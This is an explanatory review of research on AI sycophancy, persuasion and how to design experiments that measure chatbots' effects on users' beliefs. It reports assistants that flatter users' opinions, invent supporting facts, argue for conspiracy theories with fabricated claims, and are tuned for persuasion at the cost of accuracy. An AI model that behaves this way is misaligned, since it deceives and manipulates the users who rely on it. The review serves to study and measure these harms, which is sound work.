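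Their simulated user is unsure whether a claim is true. In their example, the user wonders whether vaccines are safe, and the truth is that they are. Each round has four steps:

1. The user voices an opinion, "safe" or "dangerous", with probabilities equal to their current credences.
2. The bot privately draws two facts, such as the day's headlines. Each fact has a 60% chance of favouring the truth and a 40% chance of favouring the falsehood.
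3. The bot replies with one fact. With probability π, it picks whatever would most increase the user's confidence in the opinion just voiced, making up a fact if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two at random and reports it accurately.
4. The user updates by Bayes' rule.

The bot only validates the user's latest opinion and has no plan to convince them of anything. Chandra and colleagues define a delusional spiral as a rise in the user's credence in the falsehood over the conversation. They call it catastrophic if that credence reaches 99% within the 100 rounds, a level at which someone might cancel a vaccination appointment. A user who trusts the bot starts at 50% credence, and each message multiplies or divides their odds by 1.5, so reaching 99% takes 12 more misleading messages than accurate ones.

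The researchers ran 10,000 conversations at each of 11 values of π. With an impartial bot (π = 0), catastrophic spirals were very rare. They were significantly more common at π = 0.1, and at π = 1 they happened in half of conversations. A comparison bot that made up facts at random, regardless of the user's opinion, caused fewer spirals at every value of π above zero. Falsehoods are thus only part of the problem, because a user who drifts towards "dangerous" says so more often, and the agreeable bot responds with more evidence of danger.

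Some real conversations show a similar pattern. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) analysed chat logs in which users endorsed delusions in 15.3% of their messages and chatbots did so in 28.6% of theirs. A statistical model in which each side influenced the other fitted the logs significantly better than one in which the chatbot didn't influence the user. A better fit doesn't prove causation, since something outside the conversation could have affected both sides.

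Preference training could add another feedback loop. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) describes a model by Gallacher that extends the simulation by letting the bot's sycophancy grow with the user's satisfaction. In this model, the spirals develop faster.

### A bot restricted to facts

Stopping the bot from making things up made spirals less common but did not eliminate them. When Chandra and colleagues tested a bot that could report only facts it had drawn but could choose which ones to report, spirals still increased with π, and the increase was already significant at π = 0.1.

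Suppose the bot in the simulation is always sycophantic and the user says that vaccines are dangerous. The bot can support this false opinion with a true fact unless both of the available facts favour safety, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. It can therefore support the opinion in 64% of such rounds, whereas a randomly chosen fact would do so in only 40%. When the user says that vaccines are safe, the bot can find a supporting fact 84% of the time.

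For a user whose credence in the truth is p, the chance that the next message favours the truth is 0.84p + 0.36(1 − p). At p = 0.5 this is 60%, the same as with an impartial bot. Below p ≈ 0.29 it is less than half, so the user, who mistakenly treats selected facts as random ones, tends to move further from the truth with every round. A user who starts at 50% falls below that point after receiving three more misleading facts than accurate ones. Bad luck early in the conversation can therefore start a spiral that an impartial bot would soon have corrected.

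### Warning the user

Chandra and colleagues then simulated an informed user, who knows exactly how a sycophantic bot chooses its replies but doesn't know π. This user starts by treating every value of π as equally likely and uses each reply to update their beliefs about both the vaccines and the bot. If the bot agrees with whatever the user says, the user learns to discount its replies.

Forewarning the user made catastrophic spirals much rarer at every level of sycophancy (π) but didn't eliminate them. A bot that could make things up still caused significantly more spirals than an impartial bot when π was between 0.1 and 0.5. Spirals declined from 0.6 upwards because the user quickly recognized the sycophancy. A bot that flatters occasionally is therefore more dangerous to a forewarned user than one that flatters constantly. Forewarned users did worse with a bot that had to stick to facts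 than with one that made things up, probably because carefully selected facts are harder to recognize as sycophancy.

Chandra and colleagues compare this to Bayesian persuasion, a result in economics about influencing people who know they are being influenced. In the standard example, 30 of every 100 defendants are guilty, and a judge convicts anyone who is at least 50% likely to be guilty. A prosecutor designs an investigation that implicates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge knows this, correctly concludes that an implicated defendant is 50% likely to be guilty, and convicts all 60.

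The judge's credences are accurate, though, and the same principle limits how often an informed user can become nearly certain of something false. Suppose there are 1,000 users in a world where vaccines are dangerous and 1,000 in a world where they are safe. All of them understand the bot correctly and start out 50% confident that vaccines are dangerous. Of those who reach 99% confidence, at least 99% must be right. At most 1,000 can be right, so at most about 10 can be wrong. The informed user's rate of catastrophic spirals is therefore at most about 1% on average over all values of π, although it can be higher at particular values. The user who trusts the bot completely faces a rate of up to 50%.

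By these figures, a warning that people fully understood and acted on would remove most of the danger. Chandra and colleagues reply that small rates still matter, because 0.1% of a billion users is a million people. But their settings were arbitrary, and the simulated user got information only from the bot, so the simulation can't predict how often spirals happen in real life.

### Models in which users discount flattery

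Several economists start from the opposite assumption, that users know roughly how much an assistant flatters them. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, use such a model to explain why a sycophantic chatbot in their experiment brought people with opposite leanings closer together. In the model, the assistant has an honest estimate and shifts it by an amount β in the direction the user favours. The user expects a shift of β̄ and subtracts it.

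Suppose two sisters are valuing a house they have inherited. One thinks it is worth $420,000 and the other $380,000. The assistant's honest estimate is $400,000, but it adds or subtracts $8,000 to please whoever is asking, so it tells them $408,000 and $392,000. If both expect exactly that much flattery, each works back to $400,000. If they give this figure and their own estimate equal weight, they end at $410,000 and $390,000, and the gap between them has halved. In general, the gap changes by

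w × [2(β − β̄) − G],

where G is the original gap and w is the weight that users give to the advice. Only unexpected flattery makes any difference. If the assistant shifted its estimate by $18,000 while the sisters still expected $8,000, the gap would shrink to $30,000 instead of $20,000. If they expected no flattery and got $8,000 of it, the gap would be $28,000. It would grow only if the unexpected part were more than half the original gap, or $20,000.

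Even in this model, sycophancy does some harm. The less predictable the shift, the less weight a sensible user gives the advice and the less they learn from it.

Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Advice*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, find a more serious loss. The AI in their model has more information than the user about some fact that affects the user's interests. Its objective includes both accuracy and how well off the user believes they are, so it tilts its advice towards what the user would like to believe. Sophisticated users filter out the predictable political tilt but still learn less, because the AI's messages depend less on the facts. For example, an assistant might tell supporters of a tax cut that the benefits are "modest" whether the evidence shows modest benefits or none. Even a user who knows this can't tell from the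 answer which is true. Greater sophistication helps users interpret the advice, but it can also make the advice itself worse.

In this model, users who underestimate how much the assistant tilts its answers toward their politics mistake that tilt for information, and become more polarised and more radical. The distortion matters most when people's preferences conflict with their beliefs, as with someone who wants a policy to work but suspects that it doesn't. In the usual picture of an echo chamber, by contrast, the people at risk already believe what they want to believe.

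Users' awareness of flattery doesn't remove the incentive to flatter them either. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, model a company that wants its assistant to seem as reliable on every topic as it is on the topics the company advertises. Users know how the company shades answers but not whether the assistant is that reliable on the topic at hand. If they check every answer equally often, the company does best to exaggerate, because a well-informed source gives bolder answers. If they check surprising answers sufficiently more often, it does best to move some answers towards what users already believe, because fewer of them will check those answers. The company gains nothing directly from agreement in this model, so changing the raters wouldn't remove the incentive.

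### What users assume about the assistant

The papers disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about whether users understand how the assistant behaves. The user in Batista and Griffiths' model and the uninformed user in Chandra and colleagues' simulation both think the assistant is impartial. Conlon and Schwardmann's rational users know its average level of flattery, and Egorov and Sonin consider both kinds of user. When the economists assume that users underestimate the flattery, they also find that it distorts beliefs.

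The models also measure different outcomes. Conlon and Schwardmann calculate the average effect of a single piece of advice, while Chandra and colleagues count extreme cases over 100 rounds. An assistant could bring most people's beliefs closer together and still lead a few into delusion.

Evidence from real users suggests that people who know an assistant may be too agreeable don't reliably discount its agreement. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a real personal conflict with a chatbot instructed to treat the user's actions as justified. Some participants saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the bot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They rated the bot about 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations less trustworthy and less objective than people who saw no banner did.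 But the researchers found no reliable change in how far participants thought they were in the right, or in how willing they were to make amends.

That counts against the idea that users simply subtract the flattery they expect, but it doesn't refute it. The results are compatible with the warning having slightly reduced the bot's influence, by up to about 0.2 standard deviations. Every participant talked to the sycophantic bot, so the experiment can't show how much influence the warning could have removed. Some participants may also have been discounting the flattery before they saw any warning. Whether someone behaved well in a quarrel is partly a question of values, so people might respond differently to a warning when the question is factual, such as what causes a plant disease.

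People who notice sycophancy don't always object to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern about it in roughly 9.5% of the user discussions it examined and positive feelings about it or related behaviour in about 10%. Chandra and colleagues note that two men whose delusional conversations were widely reported came to suspect their chatbots of sycophancy but continued to spiral into delusion.

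Researchers can measure the disputed assumption by asking participants how likely the assistant would have been to support their view if that view had been wrong. A gardener who answers 30% has good reason to be almost certain after five supporting messages, but one who answers 100% has no reason to become more confident. Comparing these answers with the assistant's actual behaviour would show whether users underestimate its sycophancy, and comparing them with the change in users' credences would show whether users allow for the sycophancy they expect.

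## Running an experiment on a single conversation

Models and simulations can show how an assistant might mislead people, but researchers need an experiment to find out whether it does. A researcher writes the questions, asks people what they believe, randomly assigns them to talk to the assistant or do something else, asks them again and compares the groups. The choices made at each step can change the result.

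Three large experiments used versions of this procedure. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025), a study from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared chatbots with web search on political questions. *BallotBot* (Ash, Galletta and Opocher) gave Californian voters either a chatbot or the official voter guide. Conlon and Schwardmann had 1,500 Americans make decisions about money, risk and fairness, sometimes after talking to a sycophantic assistant and sometimes without one.

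### Choosing the comparison group

The most important decision is what to compare the conversation with, because it determines what the experiment can find out. Suppose a researcher is testing an assistant that answers tenants' questions about rental deposits:

| Comparison group | What the experiment can find out |
|---|---|
| No conversation | Whether tenants know more than they would with no help |
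| Web search | Whether tenants know more than if they had looked it up themselves |
| A leaflet with the same information | Whether the conversation adds anything to the information |
| A different assistant | Which assistant leaves tenants better informed |

An assistant can do well on one of these comparisons and badly on another. Tenants who use it might end up better informed than those with no help, but worse informed than those who read the leaflet. Every group in Batista and Griffiths' number-rule experiment used some version of the assistant, so it didn't compare the assistant with no help. People did much worse with the default chatbot than with random examples, but they might have done even worse alone.

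The comparison groups need care too. If tenants in the no-conversation group skip straight to the final questions, the others may do better because they spent longer thinking about deposits. Giving them an unrelated chat of the same length removes that difference. People in a web search group may also be reading a language model's answer, since most search engines now offer AI features such as summaries, as Luettgau and colleagues point out.

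A large experiment can include several comparison groups. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues, 2026) studied genuine news photographs with false captions in the United States, India and Singapore. One group got no correction, one got links to sources, one read an explanation and one talked to a chatbot that led them through checking the picture. The chatbot group judged captions more accurately than the uncorrected group by about 0.10 standard deviations. The gains from the explanation (0.04) and the links (0.02) could have been due to chance.

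The chatbot's effect was about 0.055 standard deviations larger than the written explanation's, but this difference could be due to chance. The researchers tested each kind of correction only against no correction, so the experiment doesn't establish that the chatbot worked better.

### Writing the questions

The researcher should choose the questions, the correct answers and the main comparison before collecting any data, and publish them in a dated plan. This is called preregistration. Without it, a researcher who asks 40 questions can report only the ten on which the assistant did best. Conlon and Schwardmann limited their choice further by taking their 30 tasks from an earlier study by other economists.

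The questions should include both true and false claims. If every claim is false, an assistant that makes people doubt everything will seem to improve their beliefs. Luettgau and colleagues used eight true statements and eight false ones, and took the true ones from reports by think tanks with differing politics.

People who see questions before the conversation can also learn from them what to look up. Yu, Karatoprak Ersen and colleagues (2026), in *Search or Chat?*, avoided a quiz for this reason. They asked 194 people to list arguments for and against a proposal, such as banning bottled water, before and after using either a search engine or a chatbot. They had planned to subtract the first count from the second, but the difference meant little because most participants didn't repeat their earlier arguments. The researchers counted new arguments instead and reported the change of plan.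 They found no significant difference between the two tools. A small pilot study would probably have revealed the problem with the original measure.

Another solution is to ask some questions only after the conversation. With random assignment, the researcher can still compare the groups' final answers fairly.

### Asking before and after

Researchers who ask for credences can score them with a proper scoring rule. Luettgau and colleagues instead used a seven-point scale from disagree to agree. The scale shows which way people moved, but someone who strongly agrees might be 80% or 99% sure.

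Researchers often pay for accurate answers to give people a reason to make an effort and to say what they think rather than what suits their political party. Ash and colleagues paid 20 cents for each correct answer. Conlon and Schwardmann paid $3 on several tasks if an estimate was close enough to the right one. To reward honest credences, a researcher could pay a dollar minus the Brier loss.

Payment also encourages people to look up the answers, which is a problem when measuring beliefs. In the BallotBot experiment, the chatbot or guide stayed open beside the quiz, and participants copied more than a third of their messages to the chatbot from the survey's questions. Their scores therefore measure how well they could find answers with the tool. Closing the tool before the final questions would have shown more about what they had learned.

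Participants may also guess what the researcher hopes to find and answer accordingly. One sign of this is a change in beliefs about claims the conversation didn't cover. Conlon and Schwardmann told participants that chatbots might differ in style, but not that some were more sycophantic. Before the final questions, Jaidka and colleagues told the people who received corrections that they had seen "many true and false news" items. A remark like that can make people more suspicious regardless of what the correction said, so every group should get the same wording.

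The assistant might behave differently in a study as well. Conlon and Schwardmann's instructions told the chatbot that it was talking to a research participant. They later removed that sentence and tested the chatbot's first replies again. This time, 62% of its arguments supported the user's view, compared with 64% before, a difference that could be due to chance.

People's answers can change when they are asked the same question twice, because they think about it in between or try to be consistent. Luettgau and colleagues measured this by asking everyone about four topics but having each person research only two, chosen at random. Changes on the other two topics show how answers change without research.

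Regression to the mean can make a useless conversation look helpful. Suppose that each tenant reports a credence of 0.8 in a false claim on half of all days and 0.4 on the other half. A researcher recruits only people who report 0.8, since they seem to need the most help. When these people answer again on another day, half report 0.8 and half report 0.4, so their average credence falls to 0.6 and their average Brier loss falls from 0.64 to 0.40, even if they have had no conversation. A control group recruited the same way will show the same fall, so subtracting its change from the treated group's change removes the error.

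### Assigning people and letting them talk

The simplest method is to assign each person to one group. Conlon and Schwardmann instead had each participant do some tasks with no chat, some with the ordinary assistant and some with a more sycophantic one, in random order. Comparing people with themselves removes differences between individuals, but one conversation might affect how people approach the next. The researchers found no trend in the assistant's effect over each person's ten tasks.

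The next choice is between a script and a free conversation. At one extreme, participants in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) judged an example conversation that they hadn't taken part in. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), people answered six multiple-choice questions while a warm or neutral chatbot displayed three correct answers and three incorrect ones. *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026) describes a partly scripted chat in which a bot makes a false claim about health or nutrition. A web page, the same bot or a second bot with the title "Dr." then corrects the claim.

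A script lets researchers control what people read and change one feature at a time, such as the chatbot's warmth. But it leaves out much of what happens in real use, where people decide what to ask, misunderstand the answer and ask again.

In a free conversation, the assistant's answers depend partly on the user. For example, people with firmer views might draw more agreement from it, so if those who heard more agreement end up with stronger views, the agreement may not be the cause. Conlon and Schwardmann therefore also rated the assistant's replies to 60 standard opening messages. Participants could not have influenced those replies.

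### Analysing by assigned group

The main analysis should compare everyone assigned to the assistant with everyone assigned to the alternative, including people who barely used either one. Suppose tenants who dislike the assistant's answers close the chat after one message. If the researcher leaves them out, the assistant group will lose the tenants who disliked the answers, but the control group will still include tenants who would have disliked them.

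The BallotBot experiment shows how misleading it can be to compare people who chose to use an assistant with those who didn't. Participants could go on using their chatbot or guide for a week before a second quiz. Those who reopened the chatbot scored about nine percentage points higher than those who didn't. But they were older on average, more likely to be Democrats, and presumably more interested in the election. Ash and colleagues adjusted for several such differences but couldn't account for any they hadn't measured. The comparison between the group assigned the chatbot and the group assigned the guide showed no benefit from the chatbot.

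Dropout can cause the same problem, so researchers should report it for each group. In Luettgau and colleagues' comparison of chatbots and search, 5.9% of the chatbot group and 7.3% of the search group dropped out, a difference that could be due to chance.

### How many participants

Before recruiting anyone, the researcher has to decide how small an effect the experiment should be able to detect. One reasonable target is 0.12 standard deviations, the gain in accuracy that Conlon and Schwardmann found.

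With n people in each group, the difference between the group averages has a standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) of √(2/n) standard deviations. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real, while accepting a 5% chance of one if it isn't. The effect then has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance, plus 0.84 to reach it 80% of the time. This gives

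n = 2 × (2.8 / 0.12)² ≈ 1,090 people per group.

Measuring beliefs before the conversation can almost halve the number of people needed. If scores before and after correlate at 0.7, the first score accounts for 0.7², or 49%, of the variation in the second. Adjusting for the first score leaves only 51% of the variation, so about 555 people per group are enough.

Subtracting the first score from the second is less efficient and requires about 655 people per group. If the correlation between the two scores is below 0.5, subtraction is worse than ignoring the first score.

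Detecting an effect half as large requires four times as many people. Yu and colleagues had about 97 people per group, which gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.4 standard deviations. Their result doesn't rule out a difference as large as the one in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

### Chatbots and web search on political questions

Luettgau and colleagues ran their trials because people already ask chatbots about politics. In their survey after the UK's 2024 general election, 32% of chatbot users said they had recently used one for political information or current affairs.

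The first trial had 1,147 participants. They rated statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy, researched two of these topics and then rated the statements again. Some used a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or a Mistral model) and the others used a search engine.

In both groups, people came to agree more with true statements and less with false ones on the topics they researched than on those they didn't. This improvement was 0.26 on the scale of the researchers' statistical model (95% interval 0.19 to 0.32). The chatbot group improved by 0.02 more than the search group (interval −0.09 to 0.13). Chatbot users took about 18 minutes for both topics, compared with 20 for search users.

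The title's claim that chatbots work "as effectively" as search is stronger than these numbers support. The researchers had decided in advance that differences between −0.05 and 0.05 were too small to matter, and they took it as a sign of equivalence that their interval contained that whole range. To show equivalence, the interval would have to fit inside the range. Instead, it runs from a difference of 0.13 in the chatbots' favour to 0.09 in favour of search, and the average benefit of research was only 0.26. The trial does make it unlikely that these chatbots left people much worse informed than search did.

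A second trial, with 1,711 people, compared the standard GPT-4o with versions instructed either to support the user's existing belief or to argue for a randomly chosen side. Neither instruction had a detectable effect on accuracy. The estimated difference was 0.03, with an interval from −0.06 to 0.12, so a small effect is again possible. Each person also researched a topic only briefly, so the spirals that Chandra and colleagues simulated had little time to develop.

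After researching a topic, participants also agreed more with progressive views and less with conservative ones. The shift was about the same whether they used chatbots or search. Without the search group, researchers might have attributed it to the chatbots' political bias.

### A chatbot and a voter guide

In October 2024, Ash and colleagues gave 1,463 California voters either the state's official voter guide or BallotBot, a version of GPT-4o mini that took its answers from the guide. They asked each voter about one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties. Both groups had access to the same information, so the experiment compared two ways of getting it.

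On basic questions, which the first page or two of the guide answered, the chatbot made no difference to accuracy. On in-depth questions, where readers had to look further, accuracy was 89% with the chatbot and 76% with the guide. Chatbot users were also about seven seconds faster on the in-depth questions and five or six seconds slower on the basic ones. Ash and colleagues had decided in advance to report the two kinds of question separately, and a single average would have hidden the difference between them.

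Chatbot users were also about half as likely to be confident in a wrong answer to an in-depth question. Most of this difference is probably because they gave fewer wrong answers, so it isn't good evidence that they had become better at judging what they knew.

When people could ask their own question, chatbot users spent 80% longer on it than guide users but were no more likely to say they had found the answer. About 12% of chatbot users looked up the other ballot measures, compared with 7% of guide users. The researchers found no clear effect on turnout or on how people voted.

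A week later, participants took another quiz without either source. The two groups' scores were almost identical, at about 66%. This suggests that the chatbot's advantage had come from helping participants find answers while they had it open. Both groups may still have learned something, but the experiment couldn't measure this because it had no comparison group that had used neither source.

### Decisions with a sycophantic assistant

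Conlon and Schwardmann's participants each did ten of the 30 tasks. They might split $1,000 between savings and a stock fund, decide how much money to give a stranger, or estimate someone's tax bill. They first said which way they were leaning, such as towards giving little or a lot. Then they either decided straight away or talked to an assistant for about three minutes before deciding.

The ordinary assistant was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument that supported the user's leaning than one that didn't. The difference was 59 points for the more sycophantic version, which the researchers told to help people feel confident in their leaning.

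Yet the ordinary assistant brought people with opposite leanings closer together. Without a chat, their average decisions were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, and the assistant reduced that gap by 0.22 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth. With the more sycophantic version, the gap was about the same as with no chat. Sycophancy therefore had an effect, but something else outweighed it in the ordinary assistant.

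The no-chat group is essential to this result because people whose first answers differ partly by chance will move closer together when they answer again (regression to the mean). Random noise can also look like convergence on yes-or-no tasks, because someone already at one extreme can only move towards the other. When the researchers used how sure people were instead of their decisions on the three yes-or-no tasks, the convergence fell to 0.13 standard deviations but remained statistically significant.

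Few experts predicted this result. Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% expected a sycophantic assistant to drive people further apart. The survey drew their attention to sycophancy just before the prediction question, which may have made them more pessimistic.

The most likely explanation is that the assistant also gave people useful information. Convergence was greater when the assistant mentioned more facts or opposing arguments, and was unrelated to how long people chatted. These correlations come from free conversations, so they are weaker evidence than the comparison between assigned groups. Convergence was also greater among people who used AI at least weekly, which fits the researchers' idea that experienced users discount flattery. But frequent users may differ from other people in many other ways.

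Participants didn't prefer the more sycophantic assistant either. They rated it slightly less useful and less enjoyable, by 0.07 and 0.03 points on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to choose it again, though that difference could be due to chance. The gap between the experiment's two models was larger, with participants 5.6 percentage points more likely to choose GPT-5.2 again than the older GPT-4o. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies may already supply about as much sycophancy as users like. They tested 102 other models and found that all of them favoured the user's leaning, with no upward trend in sycophancy since 2024. However, none of the tasks was as personal as discussing a divorce, when people might want more validation than they do when estimating a tax bill.

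### Why convergence is not accuracy

People can move closer together while moving further from the truth. For any group, the average squared error is

(group average − truth)² + the variance of the group's answers.

Convergence reduces the second term, but the first can rise or fall. The two sisters valued their inherited house at $420,000 and $380,000. If it is really worth $400,000, their average squared error, calculated in thousands of dollars, is 0² + 20² = 400. If a misinformed assistant persuades them to change their estimates to $355,000 and $345,000, the gap between them shrinks from $40,000 to $10,000, but their average squared error rises to 50² + 5² = 2,525.

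Conlon and Schwardmann could check accuracy only on the seven tasks that had a correct answer. On those tasks, the ordinary assistant reduced people's average error by 0.12 standard deviations (95% confidence interval about 0.04 to 0.20). The more sycophantic version reduced it by 0.10 in one analysis and 0.04 in another, and the smaller figure could be due to chance. Yet the sycophantic version made people at least as confident in their answers as the ordinary assistant did.

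The gain in accuracy is good evidence that a sycophantic assistant can still leave people better informed than no assistant. But most of the seven tasks were calculations, such as working out a tax bill, where an assistant can supply the answer and a user has little reason to reject it. On the other 23 tasks, people's answers also became more similar, but there was no correct answer. Someone who decides to give a stranger more money after a chat may have noticed a good reason to be generous or adopted the assistant's idea of a normal amount.

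## Separating persuasion from gains in accuracy

The persuasion effect is how far a conversation moves people's beliefs in an intended direction. Researchers can measure it without knowing whether that direction is right, so a large persuasion effect doesn't by itself show that users are better informed.

Suppose a bot moves people 12 points on a 100-point scale towards whatever it argues, and 60% of the positions it argues for are true. People then move towards the truth 60% of the time and away from it 40% of the time, so the average gain in accuracy is 0.6 × 12 − 0.4 × 12 = 2.4 points, a fifth of the persuasion effect.

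The bot's benefit looks even smaller under the Brier score. If everyone starts with a credence of 0.5, the average loss falls only from 0.25 to 0.240. A bot twice as persuasive would move people 4.8 points towards the truth on average, but it would raise the average loss to 0.260, which is worse than before they talked to it. Someone who hears an argument from a source that is right 60% of the time should end up 60% confident in its conclusion, but the more persuasive bot would leave them 74% confident.

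### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, studied 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory. Each participant described the theory and the evidence for it in their own words. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of the belief over three rounds of messages, while a control group chatted with the model about something unrelated.

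Among people who discussed their theory, belief in it fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27% of them dropped below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group, and the average effect lasted at least two months. Belief fell by about six points even among people who called the theory extremely important to their worldview.

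Most such theories are implausible, so believing them less probably made users more accurate. But the model argued only against the theories. It might have succeeded because the evidence supported its arguments, or because a chatbot can argue well for anything.

The four experiments that Costello and colleagues published in 2026 can distinguish between these explanations. Each of the 3,996 participants named a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned the model to argue for or against it. An automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. The table gives the change in belief, in points, and the share of the model's main factual claims that the fact-checker rated false.

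| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

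Standard GPT-4o was about as persuasive when arguing for a theory as when arguing against it. If every theory is counted as false, it moved people an average of 12.4 points towards its assigned side but only 0.5 points towards the truth. The largest changes, however, were more often towards the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it.

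In the first experiment, participants rated the strength of the misleading bot's arguments at 4.1 out of 5, compared with 3.8 for the bot arguing against the theory. They also rated the misleading bot as more informative, more collaborative and no more biased, and their trust in AI rose slightly more after talking to it. The second experiment had similar results, but ratings pooled across all four experiments favoured the bot that argued against the theories, so the pattern may not hold for every model. Costello and colleagues suggest that people liked the misleading bot because it agreed with something they already half believed.

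People who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more, both toward the truth and away from it. Their trust made them easier to persuade but didn't help them tell good arguments from bad ones.

### Accuracy instructions, refusals and corrections

Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments made it nearly two thirds less persuasive when arguing for conspiracy theories, but barely changed how persuasive it was when arguing against them. The reduction was partly because the model failed to support the theory in 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to, often because it began listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief fell by 14.4 points in these conversations. Even in the rest, the model was only 64% as persuasive as without the instruction.

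Costello and colleagues recruited participants for this experiment separately, and these participants were about 11 years younger on average than those who had talked to the standard model. Comparing the two experiments is therefore less secure than comparing randomly assigned groups. But arguing against the theories had a similar effect in both, so the age difference is unlikely to explain the result. Within the accuracy experiment, random assignment supports the comparison between a rise of 4.6 points and a fall of 11.0.

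A model can also refuse to argue for the position it is assigned. The researchers gave GPT-5.2 the same instructions as Claude, Gemini and Grok, including permission to invent evidence. When they told it to support a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and declined to argue in another 15.6%. Participants' belief in the theory fell by 14.0 points. A study that measured only persuasion in the assigned direction would count this as a bad failure, but GPT-5.2 was the only one of the four models that left these participants with more accurate beliefs on average.

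Refusal protects people only if the model correctly identifies which claims are false. A model that argued just as firmly against a real conspiracy would mislead people, and these experiments included too few true theories to test whether this happens.

Everyone who had heard arguments for a theory later read that the AI might have used fabricated information, then talked to a second model that rebutted the false claims. After this correction, belief in the first experiment fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the last experiment, people who had heard arguments against their theory also had a corrective conversation, and they kept their more accurate beliefs. The correction was therefore selective, but participants got it within minutes and couldn't easily avoid it, whereas people misled by a chatbot at home may never see one.

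Private belief and public behaviour also changed by different amounts. In the last experiment, participants wrote mock social media posts before and after the conversation and rated how likely they were to share them. Arguments against a theory reduced the share of people willing to post in its favour by 24 percentage points, while arguments for a theory increased it by at most nine points, even when they changed beliefs just as much.

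### Conspiracy theories about recent events

A model can draw on decades of investigation to rebut a theory about the moon landings, but it has much less evidence to use a week after a shooting. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) ran two trials on such recent events. The first took place days after the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, with 472 people who held conspiratorial views about it. The second followed the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025, with 1,042 people who held conspiratorial views about that event.

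Some participants discussed the shooting with a model that tried to change their minds. Others read a list of 15 checked facts about it, or discussed with the model whether cats or dogs make better companions. Talking about the shooting reduced belief in the participant's own theory by 7.0 points more than talking about pets in the first trial, and by 7.5 points more in the second. It reduced belief by 5.6 and 6.5 points more than reading the fact list did, so the list alone had little effect.

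The comparison with the list doesn't isolate the effect of conversation, because the researchers told the model to persuade people, while the list only gave them information. A written argument against the theory would have been a closer match. Dropout also makes the first trial harder to interpret, because 32 people quit the persuasive conversation, three quit the chat about pets and nobody quit the list. The researchers cautiously counted those who left as unchanged, but under a worst-case assumption about dropout they couldn't rule out that the list had worked just as well.

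In the first trial, the model had few facts about the gunman, so it relied less on evidence than in conversations about older theories. It put more emphasis on how little was known, asked more questions and encouraged people to check reliable sources. This made people less sure of their theories but didn't increase their trust in the official explanation, which barely existed yet.

These changes in belief are harder to call gains in accuracy while investigations are still under way, though researchers could score people against an expert panel's reading of the evidence available at the time. Every participant in the analysis also began with a conspiratorial view, so the trials can't show whether the model would have talked people out of a justified suspicion.

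The second trial also shows why researchers should ask about more than one belief. In 34 conversations, the model wrongly told people that Kirk had not been killed. Those conversations could reduce someone's belief in a conspiracy while giving them a worse false belief about the event itself. The main results barely changed when Costello and colleagues left these conversations out, but the questions about conspiracies couldn't detect the new error. The follow-up surveys gave mixed results on whether conversations with the model teach people to judge later events better.

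### Political persuasion and factual claims

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) is the largest study of persuasion by chatbots. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults discussed one of 707 political positions with one of 19 models. They rated their agreement with the position on a 100-point scale before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

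The most persuasive standard model, a version of GPT-4o from March 2025, moved opinions by 11.8 points. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Giving models personal information about the participant added less than half a point. Telling them to provide facts and evidence worked better than storytelling, moral appeals and the other strategies tested. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction. Across the strategies, each extra factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

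Many of the changes that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. The researchers trained a reward model to predict how much each possible reply would change the user's mind. The assistant then generated at least 12 replies at every turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This resembles preference training, except that the reward is persuasion instead of approval.

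| Change to the model | Persuasion effect | Share of claims rated accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing replies with the reward model (open models) | +2.3 points | −2.2 percentage points |
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 points | −12.5 percentage points |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | +0.3 points (could be chance) | +4.9 percentage points |
| Telling a model to use made-up information | −0.7 points (could be chance) | −2.5 percentage points |

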